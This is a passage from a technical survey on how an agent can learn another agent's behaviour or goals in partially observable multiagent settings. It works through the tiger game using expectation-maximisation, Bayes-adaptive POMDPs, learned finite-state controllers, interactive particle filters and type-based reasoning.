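| 1.0 | 0.135 | 0.730 | 0.135 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.900 | 0.050 |

Agent i cannot separate j's behaviour from the accuracy of i's hearing using creak frequencies alone. It needs to know one of them or use other evidence, such as how often the growls suggest that the tiger has moved.

### Inferring the state along with the actions

To learn how j acts in each state of the world, agent i has to know the state in which j took each action. For instance, a player that waits until one side leads by two growls opens the right door far more often when the tiger is on the left. Agent i cannot sort its record by the tiger's location because it does not see the tiger.

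Poker players face the same difficulty even though they see every bet. Kuhn poker is a tiny version of poker played with only a king, a queen and a jack. Ganzfried considers a player who bets with the king and an opponent who folds. The opponent had the queen or the jack, but the card stays face down, so the player does not know whether to add one to the count for "folds with a queen" or "folds with a jack".

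The state also provides evidence about the action. Suppose j's true probabilities are 0.1 for opening each door and 0.8 for listening, and i hears a creak from the left. From the creak alone, the probability that j opened the left door is 0.67. If i was 97 per cent sure that the tiger was on the left and now also hears a growl from the right, the tiger has probably moved, which can happen when a door is opened, so the probability rises to 0.83. A growl from the left would instead lower it to 0.56.

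In robot soccer, changes in the state are often the only evidence of a player's actions. Albrecht and Stone describe a system by Ledezma and colleagues that learned from recordings of past games. One classifier inferred a player's latest action from two successive states of the field, and another used the inferred action to predict the player's next one.

### Filling in the missing actions

Expectation-maximisation is a general way to estimate probabilities when part of the record is missing. In the creak example, it works like this:

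1. Start with a guess, such as a probability of 1/3 for each of j's actions.
2. For each round, use the current guess to calculate how probable each action was, given the sound that i heard.
3. Add these probabilities up over all the rounds to get an expected count for each action.
4. Divide the expected counts by the number of rounds to get a new guess, and go back to step 2.

Suppose i hears 135 left creaks, 730 silences and 135 right creaks in 1,000 rounds. Under the first guess, the probability that j opened the left door is 0.90 after a left creak and 0.05 after silence or a right creak. The expected number of left-door openings is therefore 135 × 0.90 + 730 × 0.05 + 135 × 0.05 = 164.75, so the new estimate is 0.165. The next passes give 0.121, 0.108 and 0.103, and the estimate approaches 0.1. The correction formula gives the same value, but expectation-maximisation never produces a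 negative probability, and it also works when the unobserved part is a long sequence of decisions.

Nguyen and colleagues use it in this way for card games and negotiations. For each play, their program lists every course of events that fits what i saw. It weights each one by the probability of the deal and by the current estimate of the opponent's strategy. It can then work out $N(I,a)$, the expected number of times that the opponent chose action $a$ in situation $I$, where a situation includes everything the opponent knew at the time. The new estimate is

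$$\sigma(a \mid I) = \frac{N(I,a) + \lambda(I,a)}{\sum_{a'} \big(N(I,a') + \lambda(I,a')\big)}$$

Here $\lambda(I,a)$ is a small count added in advance, like the starting counts in the Dirichlet example. No pass makes the estimate less probable given the data and the prior. This kind of procedure can stop at a local maximum that is not the global one, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that suitable values of $\lambda$ prevent this.

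They tested the method on Leduc poker, a small poker game in which the opponent's card stays hidden if anyone folds, and on two versions of a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, in which players never learn what the items are worth to each other. The opponents' action probabilities were chosen at random. The score was the payoff i lost by planning with its estimate, scaled so that 0 is a perfect response and 1 is the loss from assuming the opponent chooses all actions equally often. With 100 observed plays for each situation the opponent could face, the scores were between 0.021 and 0.058.

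That amounts to 46,800 hands of Leduc poker and about 5.9 million rounds of the larger negotiation game when i moves first, which is a lot of data. The learner also played at random while collecting the data, which gave it the variety that identifiability requires. Ganzfried's experiment was less artificial in this respect, because the learner played best responses to its current estimate throughout, but it used Kuhn poker, which has only six situations per player. In 3,000 hands against each of 100 random opponents, the learner's expected payoff rose to 0.573 per hand, compared with 0.576 for a player that knew the opponent's strategy and 0.173 for the best equilibrium strategy.

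Expectation-maximisation gives a single best estimate. To find out how uncertain that estimate is, i can use Gibbs sampling, which draws the missing actions at random. In the creak example, i draws an action for each round according to the probabilities in step 2, counts the results, and draws new values for j's action probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution with those counts. After enough repetitions of these steps, the sampled values show the range of plausible action distributions.

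If the state carries over from one round to the next, i has to sample the whole sequence of states jointly. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs*, do this in two passes. The backward pass calculates how well each possible state at each moment explains the later observations. The forward pass then samples the states from first to last. Katt et al. use the sampled sequence to learn how a single agent's environment works, but i could apply the method to another agent by including j's action in the hidden state.

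### Putting the counts into the hidden state

These methods analyse a record after the event, but i usually has to act while it learns. In *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007) include the counts in the hidden state, so the agent has a belief about the counts as well as about the tiger's location.

Suppose i starts with counts of (1, 1, 1) for j's actions, where the first count is for opening the left door, and hears a creak from the left. It now believes the counts are (2, 1, 1) with probability 0.90, and (1, 2, 1) or (1, 1, 2) with probability 0.05 each. Its estimate of the probability that j will open the left door next time is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.475. If i had seen j open the left door, the estimate would be 0.50.

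Ross and colleagues designed the model for a single agent that does not know how its actions change the world or how reliable its senses are. It keeps transition counts $\phi$ and observation counts $\psi$, and updates its belief by

$$b'(s',\phi',\psi') \propto \sum_{s,\phi,\psi} b(s,\phi,\psi)\,T_\phi(s,a,s')\,O_\psi(s',a,o)$$

In this formula, $T_\phi$ and $O_\psi$ are the probabilities computed from the counts, and the sum includes only cases where adding one transition and one observation turns $\phi$ and $\psi$ into $\phi'$ and $\psi'$. Each combination of a state and a set of counts is one hypothesis about the world and its past. Ross and colleagues prove that the number of hypotheses stays finite, but it can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two positions for the tiger, 20 steps can produce up to about two million hypotheses, so a practical program keeps only some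 of them.

The first experiment used the tiger game with one player that did not know how accurate its hearing was. Its starting counts implied an accuracy of 62.5 per cent instead of the true 85. Its rewards and estimates improved over 100 episodes. Keeping the two most probable hypotheses was enough, whereas a program that chose its hypotheses at random needed 64.

The second experiment comes closer to estimating another agent's actions. A robot had to follow one of two people across an open area without knowing which one it was following or how each tended to move. It saw the person's position 80 per cent of the time and otherwise saw nothing. One person mostly stood still or went north or east, and the other went east 80 per cent of the time. The robot kept separate counts of each person's movements. It learned to follow the person much better when it kept the 16 hypotheses that best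 preserved its estimates of future reward, but with 64 random hypotheses it did no better than with its starting counts. Neither person's movements depended on what they saw or remembered, so this was the simplest kind of action distribution to learn.

### What to count when there are two agents

When the other agent has a memory, i has to decide what its counts should record. Oliehoek and Amato, in *Best Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Systems with State Uncertainty* (2014), include j's internal state $I_j$ in the hidden state. This might be j's memory of what it has heard, or its current node in a finite-state controller. They then count how often each combination of world state, internal state and action by i leads to each new combination and observation. The probability they are estimating is

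$$\bar D(s',I_j',o_i \mid s,I_j,a_i) = \sum_{a_j,\,o_j} T(s,a_i,a_j,s')\,O(s',a_i,a_j,o_i,o_j)\,\beta_j(I_j,a_j,o_j,I_j')\,\pi_j(a_j \mid I_j)$$

where $\beta_j$ gives the probability that j's internal state changes in this way. The counts cover the combined effect of the world, both agents' senses and j's policy. If i does not know j's policy, it therefore needs no separate model of it. When i's reward depends on what j does, j's latest action becomes part of its internal state.

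*Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* (Ng, Boakye and colleagues, 2012) describes an agent that counts transitions and both its own and j's observations. It predicts j's actions with an intentional model instead of counting them, and it assumes it knows j's rewards. Its predictions change as it learns more about the world and about how accurate j's observations are.

| Method | What i learns from the counts | Where j's action probabilities come from |
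|---|---|---|
| Creak correction, expectation-maximisation | j's action distribution | the counts |
| Ross and colleagues, tiger game | how well i hears | there is no other agent |
| Ross and colleagues, following people | how each person moves | the counts |
| Oliehoek and Amato | the combined effect of world, senses and j's policy | included in the combined effect |
| Ng and colleagues | how actions change the world, and how well both agents hear | solving j's decision problem |

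If i could see the hidden states, the ratios between its counts would approach the true probabilities. But i has only a belief about the counts, and Oliehoek and Amato point out that under their method this belief may never converge. This is the identifiability problem again, since no observation can distinguish between two sets of counts that predict the same observations. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2018) repeats the warning and adds that the number of counts grows with the square of the number of states, so copying them during planning takes a lot of computation.

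In Oliehoek and Amato's experiments with the team version of the tiger game, agent i played 250 episodes of three steps each. Its reward came close to the optimum both when it knew j's policy and had to learn how the game worked (optimum 5.19) and when it did not know the policy (optimum −0.28). These figures do not show how much reward i lost by not knowing j's policy, because j behaved differently in the two tests. In the second, j only listened, which is about the easiest policy to learn. In a harder test, i had to meet j on a grid of four squares, where j always went to the top left corner and stayed there. Agent i learned faster when it knew j's policy, but even after 250 episodes its reward was well short of the optimum.

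Ng and colleagues had one agent in the tiger game with creaks learn the 12 probabilities of what it hears when both players listen. The results depended heavily on how many hypotheses the program kept. The table gives the average reward per episode, the error in the learned probabilities, and the computing time per episode. The error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate.

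| | 4 hypotheses | 8 hypotheses | 16 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −15.9 | −6.3 | −1.8 |
| Final error | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Seconds | 0.22 | 1.09 | 4.53 |

When both agents had to learn, each earned less than a single learner did against an informed opponent. In two tests against the same fully informed opponent, one learner listened more and earned substantially less when it wrongly assumed that the opponent was also still learning.

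In another test, the tiger returned to the left door 75 per cent of the time after an agent opened a door, and the agents had to learn this probability too. They earned rewards similar to those of agents that knew the true probabilities, but their estimates of where the tiger would go remained poor. Ng and colleagues explain that an agent finds out where the tiger is only by opening a door, so it gets too little information to learn how the tiger moves.

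## Is it enough to model behaviour, or must goals and beliefs be modelled too?

Counting another agent's actions gives i only their average frequencies, which rarely match the probabilities at a given move if that agent has a memory. For example, the player who waits until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other opens a door on 27 per cent of its moves overall. But the probability that it opens a door next is 0 after 0, 1 or 3 moves of listening since its last opening, and 0.745 after 2 or 4.

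Agent i can lose points by relying on j's average behaviour. Suppose i knows that j has just opened a door, and the growl i heard at that moment came from the left, so i's belief in "tiger left" is 0.85. Agent i listens again, hears a growl and a creak, both from the left, and has one step remaining. Agent j cannot have opened another door so soon, so the creak is a false alarm and both growls are evidence of where the tiger is now. The belief rises to 0.970, and opening the right door gains 6.7 points on average. If i uses j's overall frequencies instead, it gives only a 0.30 probability that j listened. Its belief is then 0.886, just under the 0.9 threshold for opening the door, so it listens and loses 1 point.

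Agent i therefore needs its model of j to include memory. A behavioural model can store this memory in a set of nodes, and an intentional model stores it in the belief attributed to j.

### Controllers with an unknown number of nodes

Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2016), in *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs*, use finite-state controllers whose actions are random but whose memory is not. In node $q$, j takes action $a$ with probability $\theta_q(a)$. After j has acted and perceived $o$, it goes to the node $\tau(q,a,o)$, and chance plays no part in this. If we know what j perceived, the probability of a whole series of actions is a simple product:

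$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid o_2,\dots,o_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \theta_{q_t}(a_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = \tau(q_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$$

The rule of waiting for a lead of two growls needs five nodes: one for no lead, two for a lead of one on either side, and two for a lead of two on either side. A lead of $n$ needs $2n+1$ nodes. Agent j's actions under this rule are deterministic, but Panella and Gmytrasiewicz allow random actions because this makes the search for a good controller more efficient. A nearly right controller then gives j's actual moves a low probability instead of zero, so a program can improve it gradually.

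Agent i does not know how many nodes j's controller has. To leave the number open, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz use a stick-breaking prior. Imagine a stick of length 1. Break off a random share of it, then a random share of what remains, and so on without end. The length of piece $k$ is

$$\pi_k = \mu_k \prod_{h<k} (1-\mu_h), \qquad \mu_k \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1,\alpha)$$

and it gives the probability that any particular link in the controller leads to node $k$. There are infinitely many pieces, but only the nodes that j can reach from its starting node matter, and their number is finite.

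If a program draws the links one at a time, the same prior takes a simpler form. The next link leads to an existing node with probability proportional to the number of links that already lead there (the starting node begins with one), and to a new node with probability proportional to $\alpha$. Suppose that j hears only growls in the tiger game. Each node then has six outgoing links, one for each combination of three actions and two growls. With $\alpha = 1$, the probability that all six links from the starting node lead back to it is

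$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac45 \times \tfrac56 \times \tfrac67 = \tfrac17$$

and in that case the controller has a single node. With $\alpha = 5$, the probability is only 1 in 462. The rule also makes well-connected nodes attract further links. This suits an agent that often returns to the same state of mind, as j does each time it has opened a door.

Each node's action distribution has a Dirichlet prior, so the counts from the previous section still apply, now with a separate set for each node. They determine when an extra node is worth having. Suppose j alternates between listening and opening the right door, and every action has a starting count of 1. After three moves of each kind, the record has a probability of 0.0018 under a single node. Under two nodes, one for each action, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which is 5.6 times as high. After six moves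 of each kind, the probability is 107 times as high under two nodes as under one. The learned controller can therefore grow with the record, if j's behaviour is complex enough to need it.

### Sampling the controller and the hidden record together

To learn a controller by counting, i would need to know what j did and heard. To work out what j probably did and heard, it helps to know the controller. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz deal with this by alternating between the two. Their program starts from a guess and repeats these steps:

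1. Pick one link of the controller at random and redraw the node it leads to. Nodes with many incoming links are more likely, and so are nodes that make j's supposed actions more probable.
2. On every fiftieth pass, propose splitting one node into two or merging two nodes into one. A useful new node may need several links to change together, and a program that changes one link at a time can get stuck.
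3. Redraw the whole hidden record, meaning the states of the world, j's actions and j's observations, so that it fits both the current controller and what i observed. This takes a backward and a forward pass, as in the method of Katt and colleagues.
4. Redraw $\alpha$ and the weight of the Dirichlet prior.

After 5,000 passes, the program discards the first half and keeps every hundredth controller from the rest, which leaves 25. Agent i then adds these controllers, and the node that j occupies in each, to the hidden state of its planning problem. It has 25 guesses about j instead of one, so its predictions reflect how unsure it still is.

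The method assumes nothing about j's preferences, but it assumes that i knows how the world works and how accurately j perceives it. *Multiagent Stochastic Planning With Bayesian Policy Recognition* (Panella, 2013) had tried to do without the assumption about j's perception. Its program had to learn how accurately j perceives the world along with j's controller, in one version without knowing how many observations j could have, and it still predicted j's actions well. However, the program had access to the state of the world and j's actions. An agent that observes neither may be unable to separate the accuracy of j's perception from j's policy, for the same reason that creak frequencies alone could not separate j's habits from the accuracy of i's hearing.

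### How well the controllers predict

Panella and Gmytrasiewicz tested the method on three problems. In all of them, j followed a fixed controller and did not respond to i.

| Problem | Agent j | Agent i | Nodes in j's controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger game | looks for the prize | looks for the prize | 5 |
| Maze, 3 by 4 cells | tries to reach a corner, mostly without knowing where it is | chases j and sees its position with accuracy 0.8 | 42 |
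| Drone search, 5 by 5 cells | tries to reach a safe house | tries to intercept j and sees its position with accuracy 0.9 | 36 |

At first, agent i could see everything that j did and perceived. In the tiger game, 64 steps were enough to learn a five-node controller that predicted j almost perfectly. In the drone search, the number of nodes in the learned controller approached 36 as the record grew. In the maze, the learned controllers stayed smaller than the true one even when their predictions were nearly as good. Agent j spent less than 1 per cent of its time in more than half of its 42 nodes, so i had little evidence about those nodes and rarely needed them to predict j.

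In the main test, i had only its own noisy observations. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz compared its rewards with those of three other agents. One assumed that all of j's actions were equally likely, another used j's true long-run frequencies, and the last knew j's true controller. In all three problems, i earned more with the learned controllers than the agents using the uniform and frequency models did, and with more data its rewards approached those of the agent that knew j's controller. The result was most striking in the maze, where 256 observations, the shortest record tried there, were enough for i to gain about 90 per cent of the difference in reward between the uniform model and the true controller. The learned controllers were usually smaller than those learned with a full view of j, because noise hid the finer patterns.

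So i can benefit from a model that is far from complete. How much data i needs depends on how much j remembers. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Learning of Other Agents' Policies in Interactive POMDPs*, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz (2015) set j's hearing accuracy in the tiger game to 0.96, 0.85 or 0.7, for which the best controllers have three, five and seven nodes respectively. Agent i had to observe the seven-node player for longer before performing well.

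### Learning while playing

In these experiments, i watched first and played afterwards. In their 2017 article, Panella and Gmytrasiewicz had i learn during play by fitting new controllers every 500 steps to its latest 500 observations. They used the version of the tiger game in which the prize is worth 50 if both agents open the same door, with perfectly accurate creaks. Against a j that followed the five-node controller, i's rewards soon rose to about 8.3 per step, the most it could have earned had it known the controller from the start. Agent j earned even more, 9.3 per step, without learning anything, because i had started to open doors at the same time as j.

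The method also worked when j had no controller and planned each move by simulating possible futures. In the drone search, i at first flew towards j's current position, but after learning it flew to where j was going to be.

When both agents learned about each other, the outcome depended on their goals. Two agents that both wanted to share the prize settled into a common rhythm: they listened once, then both opened the door opposite the growl. This looks rash, since it means acting on a belief of 0.85. But both agents pick the safe door with probability 0.7225, and only i does so with probability 0.1275, so opening a door brings i

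$$0.7225 \times 50 + 0.1275 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = 22.4$$

on average. With the cost of listening in between, that makes 10.7 per step, and neither agent can do better by changing its own policy. They had reached an equilibrium without knowing anything about each other's preferences.

Panella and Gmytrasiewicz then reversed the bonus, so that an agent received 50 only if the other did not open the same door. The two agents learned to take turns, with one listening while the other opened a door, and earned about 13 per step. The learned controllers shrank to about two nodes, since i could predict only whether j would listen or open a door. When one agent wanted to share and the other did not, their rewards never settled, because each exploited the other's habits until the other learned new ones. Fitting the controllers more often, every 200 steps, gave the same pattern.

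### Solving the other agent's problem

Intentional models predict an agent j's actions by solving j's decision problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi connect these models with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended treating other agents as rational and called this an "intentional stance".

The difficulty is that j may be thinking about i as well. Intentional models therefore have levels.

- At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the world and treats the other agent as noise. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is a single number, such as 0.7 for "tiger left".
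- At level 1, it has beliefs about the world and about the other agent's level-0 belief. For each position of the tiger, this is a curve showing how likely each number between 0 and 1 is.
- At level 2, it has beliefs about which such curves the other agent might have in mind.

Nobody can write down a level-2 belief in full, because the curves can have any shape and some would need an unlimited number of parameters. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that a belief at level 2 or above cannot assign a probability to every belief the other agent might hold. In practice, i considers only a few of j's possible beliefs. In their level-2 tests, i gave equal probability to j having no idea what i believed and to j thinking that i probably knew where the tiger was.

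### The interactive particle filter

Even at level 1, j could have infinitely many beliefs, and i can't solve j's problem for each of them. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz use a sample instead. A particle filter represents a belief by a collection of possible states, called particles, and a state that is twice as probable appears about twice as often. In their interactive particle filter, each particle contains a state of the world and a model of j, including j's belief. After i acts and observes, the program does the following:

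1. For each particle, it solves j's decision problem and draws an action from j's best ones.
2. It draws the new state of the world, given both agents' actions.
3. It makes one copy of the particle for each thing that j might have perceived, and updates j's belief accordingly.
4. It gives each copy a weight: the probability that j perceived this, multiplied by the probability of what i perceived.
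5. It draws a new collection of the original size, picking copies in proportion to their weights.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz illustrate this with two particles. In both, j's belief is 0.5, but the tiger is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An uninformed j listens. Agent i also listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. Each particle splits into two:

| Tiger | j's new belief in "left" | Probability of what j heard | Probability of what i heard | Weight |
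|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.650 |
| left | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.765 | 0.115 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.020 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.135 | 0.115 |

The weights, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.0225 and 0.1275, the same as in the exact belief update for this case. The last step introduces the error. If the program keeps only two particles, the tiger is on the left in both of them 72 per cent of the time, and i then becomes certain that it is there, although the probability is 0.85. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz show that the result converges to the exact belief as the number of particles grows.

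At level 2, updating j's belief in step 3 requires a particle filter of its own. With $N$ particles at every level, i has to solve on the order of $N^l$ decision problems at level $l$: a thousand at level 1 if $N$ is 1,000, but a million at level 2. The time for one belief update in the tiger game, on a desktop computer of the time, rose accordingly:

| | 500 particles | 1,000 particles |
|---|---|---|
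| Level 1 | 0.15 seconds | 0.33 seconds |
| Level 2 | 2 minutes 23 seconds | 11 minutes 41 seconds |

Using a regular grid of j's possible beliefs instead of a sample took much longer, at 85 seconds for level 1 and 77 minutes for level 2 with 1,000 grid points. The filter therefore makes level 1 practical but does not remove the exponential growth.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz also measured how far the resulting plans fell short of the best expected reward in the tiger game. For two-step plans, the largest shortfall they observed was 5.6 points with 100 particles and zero with 1,000. For three-step plans, the largest shortfalls were 4.4 and 2.8 points, respectively. The limits they could prove on the shortfall were much looser, for instance 41.5 points for two steps and 1,000 particles, and they derived them only for level 1. At higher levels, a small error in j's sampled belief can change j's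 predicted action completely.

### Learning what the other agent wants

The interactive particle filter assumes i knows everything about j except j's beliefs. *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs* (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018) lets i learn the rest too. In its version of the tiger game, eight numbers describe j: its initial belief, two probabilities for how it thinks the tiger moves, two for how well it thinks it hears, and three rewards. Agent i starts with 2,000 particles, each with its own eight numbers. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rewards between −200 and 200. After each update, the program shifts every number slightly at random so i can try values that were not in the original sample.

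Agent j waited for three growls in a row from the same side before opening the opposite door. After 50 steps, the averages of i's particles were very close to the true values:

| | True value | Learned average |
|---|---|---|
| Initial belief in "tiger left" | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Tiger stays put when j listens | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Tiger is on the left after j opens a door | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Growl is correct when j listens | 0.85 | 0.82 |
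| Growl comes from the left after j opens a door | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Reward for listening | −1 | −0.95 |
| Reward for finding the tiger | −100 | −99.23 |
| Reward for finding the prize | 10 | 10.09 |

The value is 0.67 because j is at level 0. It treats i's three actions as equally likely, so it expects the tiger to stay put with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2.

The estimated rewards match j's true rewards more closely than the observations can explain. If we multiply all of j's rewards by 1.5, to −1.5, −150 and 15, its best policy doesn't change, so i could not distinguish the two sets using any record of j's behaviour. Both sets also lie within the range that i started with. Agent i can learn from its observations how j's rewards compare with one another, but not that the penalty for the tiger is 100 points rather than 150. The close match must be partly due to the sampling procedure or to chance.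 A reviewer of the conference version raised a related doubt (NeurIPS, 2018), asking how i could learn j's rewards when its observations contain no signal about them. The reviewer accepted the reply that the rewards are part of each sampled model. That explains how the program can search for the rewards, but not how it could determine their scale from j's behaviour.

The scale makes no difference when predicting j's actions. Han and Gmytrasiewicz compared how well i's intentional model, a frequency model and a uniform model predicted three versions of j: the patient player just described, one that alternated between listening and opening a door, and one that always listened. As i gathered more observations, the intentional model made clearly fewer errors than the other two, and the frequency model came second. In the conference version (Han and Gmytrasiewicz, 2018), i also learned the level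 at which j reasons.

### When the other agent makes mistakes

An intentional model that assumes perfect choices can fail after a single unexpected action. Suppose that in all of i's particles, j has one step left and a belief of 0.85, so its optimal action is to listen. If j opens the right door instead, that action has probability zero under every particle, and i cannot use Bayes' rule to update its belief.

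Softmax, the choice rule in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, avoids this by making better actions more likely without ruling out the others. With the expected payoff $Q(b,a)$ in place of an estimated cost, the probability of action $a$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,Q(b,a))$. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches perfect rationality. In the tiger game with one step left, the rule gives these probabilities:

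| | Belief 0.85: listens | Belief 0.85: opens right | Belief 0.97: listens | Belief 0.97: opens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.634 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.683 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under this rule, worse mistakes are less likely. Opening the right door with a belief of 0.85 is 5.5 points worse than listening, so with $\beta = 0.1$ it happens quite often. Opening the left door is 82.5 points worse than listening and almost never happens. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) builds the rule into an I-POMDP whose agents choose this way and assume that their partners do too.

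The rule adds another unknown, $\beta$. Doubling all of j's rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged, so i cannot tell whether j cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares less and chooses carefully. The rule also covers only one kind of irrationality, in which worse mistakes are less likely. An agent that opens the left door on every third move out of habit, whatever it has heard, makes its worst mistakes as readily as its mildest ones. A three-node controller describes this agent exactly.

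### What each kind of model is good for

Intentional models have their clearest advantage when the situation changes. Suppose i has watched j wait for a lead of two growls, and then j's hearing accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.65, so that the best rule requires a lead of five. If i has the right intentional model and knows about the change, it can work out the new rule at once. A learned controller would keep predicting an opening after a lead of two, and i would have to learn j's behaviour again. The same problem arises within a single game if j rarely visits some of its nodes, as in the maze, because i has almost no data for a behavioural model of what j does there, although j's goals still apply.

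Intentional models should also need fewer observations, because there is less to learn. Eight numbers described j completely in Han and Gmytrasiewicz's experiment, whereas a five-node controller for the tiger game has 30 links and five action distributions. Han and Gmytrasiewicz's agent needed 50 steps and Panella and Gmytrasiewicz's needed 64, but these results do not establish how large the advantage is, because the second agent could observe everything j did and heard, and the two agents faced different opponents.

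These advantages depend on i having the right idea of j's goals, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. One player in Han and Gmytrasiewicz's experiment always listened because its reward for listening was as large as the prize. A player with ordinary preferences but useless hearing would also always listen, since opening a door blindly loses 45 points on average. As long as nothing changes, i can predict either player perfectly without knowing which one it faces. If j's hearing then improved, the player with ordinary preferences would start to open doors, but the one rewarded for listening would have no reason to. Intentional models extend to new situations, but i may not be able to tell from the old situation which model is right. Han and Gmytrasiewicz similarly note that the simpler j's policy is, the more models produce it.

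Behavioural models avoid this problem because they do not model goals. They do not assume that j is rational, and they do not lead to beliefs about beliefs. Using them also takes less computation. Once i has a controller, it can look up j's action distribution in the current node, whereas the interactive particle filter solves a decision problem for every particle. Learning the controller still takes thousands of passes over the record, and sampling the hidden actions makes each pass slower. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers asked why anyone would use intentional models for larger problems when such small ones needed up to 2,000 samples and long running times.

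No experiment described here compares learned controllers with learned intentional models. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz compared their controllers with a uniform model, a frequency model and the true model. Han and Gmytrasiewicz compared their intentional model with a uniform model and a frequency model, neither of which has a memory. The intentional model may have done better because it took account of j's goals, or because it kept track of what j had probably heard, which a controller can also do. In *IPOMDP-Net*, Han and Gmytrasiewicz built the structure of an I-POMDP into a neural network, which coped better with larger, unfamiliar environments than a network without a model of the other agent. This result gives some further support for modelling the other agent, but the comparison does not include a learned controller either.

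The two approaches can also be combined. Panella suggested learning j's controller first and then inferring from it which rewards would make j behave that way. Agent i could then begin by predicting j from the controller, and use the inferred rewards when it needs to predict j in a new setting.

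## What happens if the agent picks from a list of candidate policies and the true one is missing?

Learning a controller from scratch can take hundreds of observations, and agent i often has to act well before then. A quicker approach is to list a few policies that j might be following and find out which one fits. The literature usually calls these candidates "types", and Albrecht and Stone describe several sources for them. An expert can write them, i can reuse models of agents it has met before, or a program can generate them from the task. Any rule that maps a history to action probabilities can be a candidate, including a controller or an intentional model. If the list contains j's policy, or one close enough to it, a few observations are often enough to pick it out.

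### Weighing the candidates

Agent i gives each candidate $k$ a starting weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to one. After an observation $o_i$, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

$$w_k' = \frac{w_k\,P(o_i \mid k)}{\sum_l w_l\,P(o_i \mid l)}, \qquad P(o_i \mid k) = \sum_{a_j} P(o_i \mid a_j)\,\pi_k(a_j)$$

As in an I-POMDP, i estimates j's action distribution by averaging the candidates' distributions with these weights. If a candidate has a memory, i also has to keep track of what j would probably remember under that candidate.

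Suppose that i only listens in the tiger game and considers two candidate policies for j. The quiet candidate listens with probability 0.8 and the restless one with probability 0.4, and each opens the two doors equally often. Leaving the growls aside, i hears silence with probability 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.73 under the quiet candidate and 0.39 under the restless one. Each silence multiplies the odds in favour of the quiet candidate by 0.73/0.39, or about 1.87, whereas seeing j listen would multiply them by 2. A creak from either side multiplies the odds by 0.44, whereas seeing j open the door would multiply them by 0.33.

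| i has heard | Weight of the quiet candidate | Weight if i saw j's actions | Estimated probability that j listens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| one silence | 0.652 | 0.667 | 0.661 |
| two silences | 0.778 | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| three silences | 0.868 | 0.889 | 0.747 |
| three silences, then a creak | 0.744 | 0.727 | 0.698 |

The estimates in the last column come from the creaks. If j follows the quiet candidate, i typically needs about 19 rounds to reach odds of 100 to 1 in its favour, or 14 if i sees j's actions. The starting weights can matter for much longer than that. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) found in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that these weights can have a significant effect on long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead i plans.

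### Joining an unfamiliar team

Ad hoc teamwork research studies agents that have to join a team without first practising with it or agreeing on a plan. If the agent has worked with several teams before, those teams can be its candidates.

An earlier method used Bayes' rule with a separate POMDP for each combination of team and task. In tests on problems with up to about 4,800 states, computing a best response could take 12 hours. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaces Bayes' rule with a neural network. The agent first plays with each known team on each task and learns a policy that works well for that combination. It records its own actions and observations, and the network learns to estimate from these records how probable each combination is. In a new game, the agent mixes its learned policies according to these probabilities. It never sees its teammates' actions or the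 full state of the world, even in training.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the agent in two grid games, one about collecting apples and one about hunting prey, with up to 970,200 states. The agent saw only the 5 by 5 cells around it. Teams followed one of three strategies, and tasks differed in the direction from which each member had to approach a target. A score of 0 meant that the agent did no better than one acting at random, and a score of 1 that it did as well as the team member it replaced. One version of RecBayes scored at least 0.90 in 10 of 12 settings, and another did so in 11. These scores look better than the underlying times, because a random agent is extremely slow. The table shows the average number of steps to finish for the second version:

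| What the agent had to identify | Original member | Learned policy, told team and task | RecBayes | Random | RecBayes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| task, apples, 7 by 7 grid | 6.9 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 222.6 | 0.96 |
| team, prey, 10 by 10 grid | 42.2 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 271.1 | 1.10 |
| task, prey, 10 by 10 grid | 12.1 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 457.7 | 0.89 |

In the last row, the team took almost five times as long as it did with its original member, although results varied widely between games. Knowing the task would have removed most of the delay.

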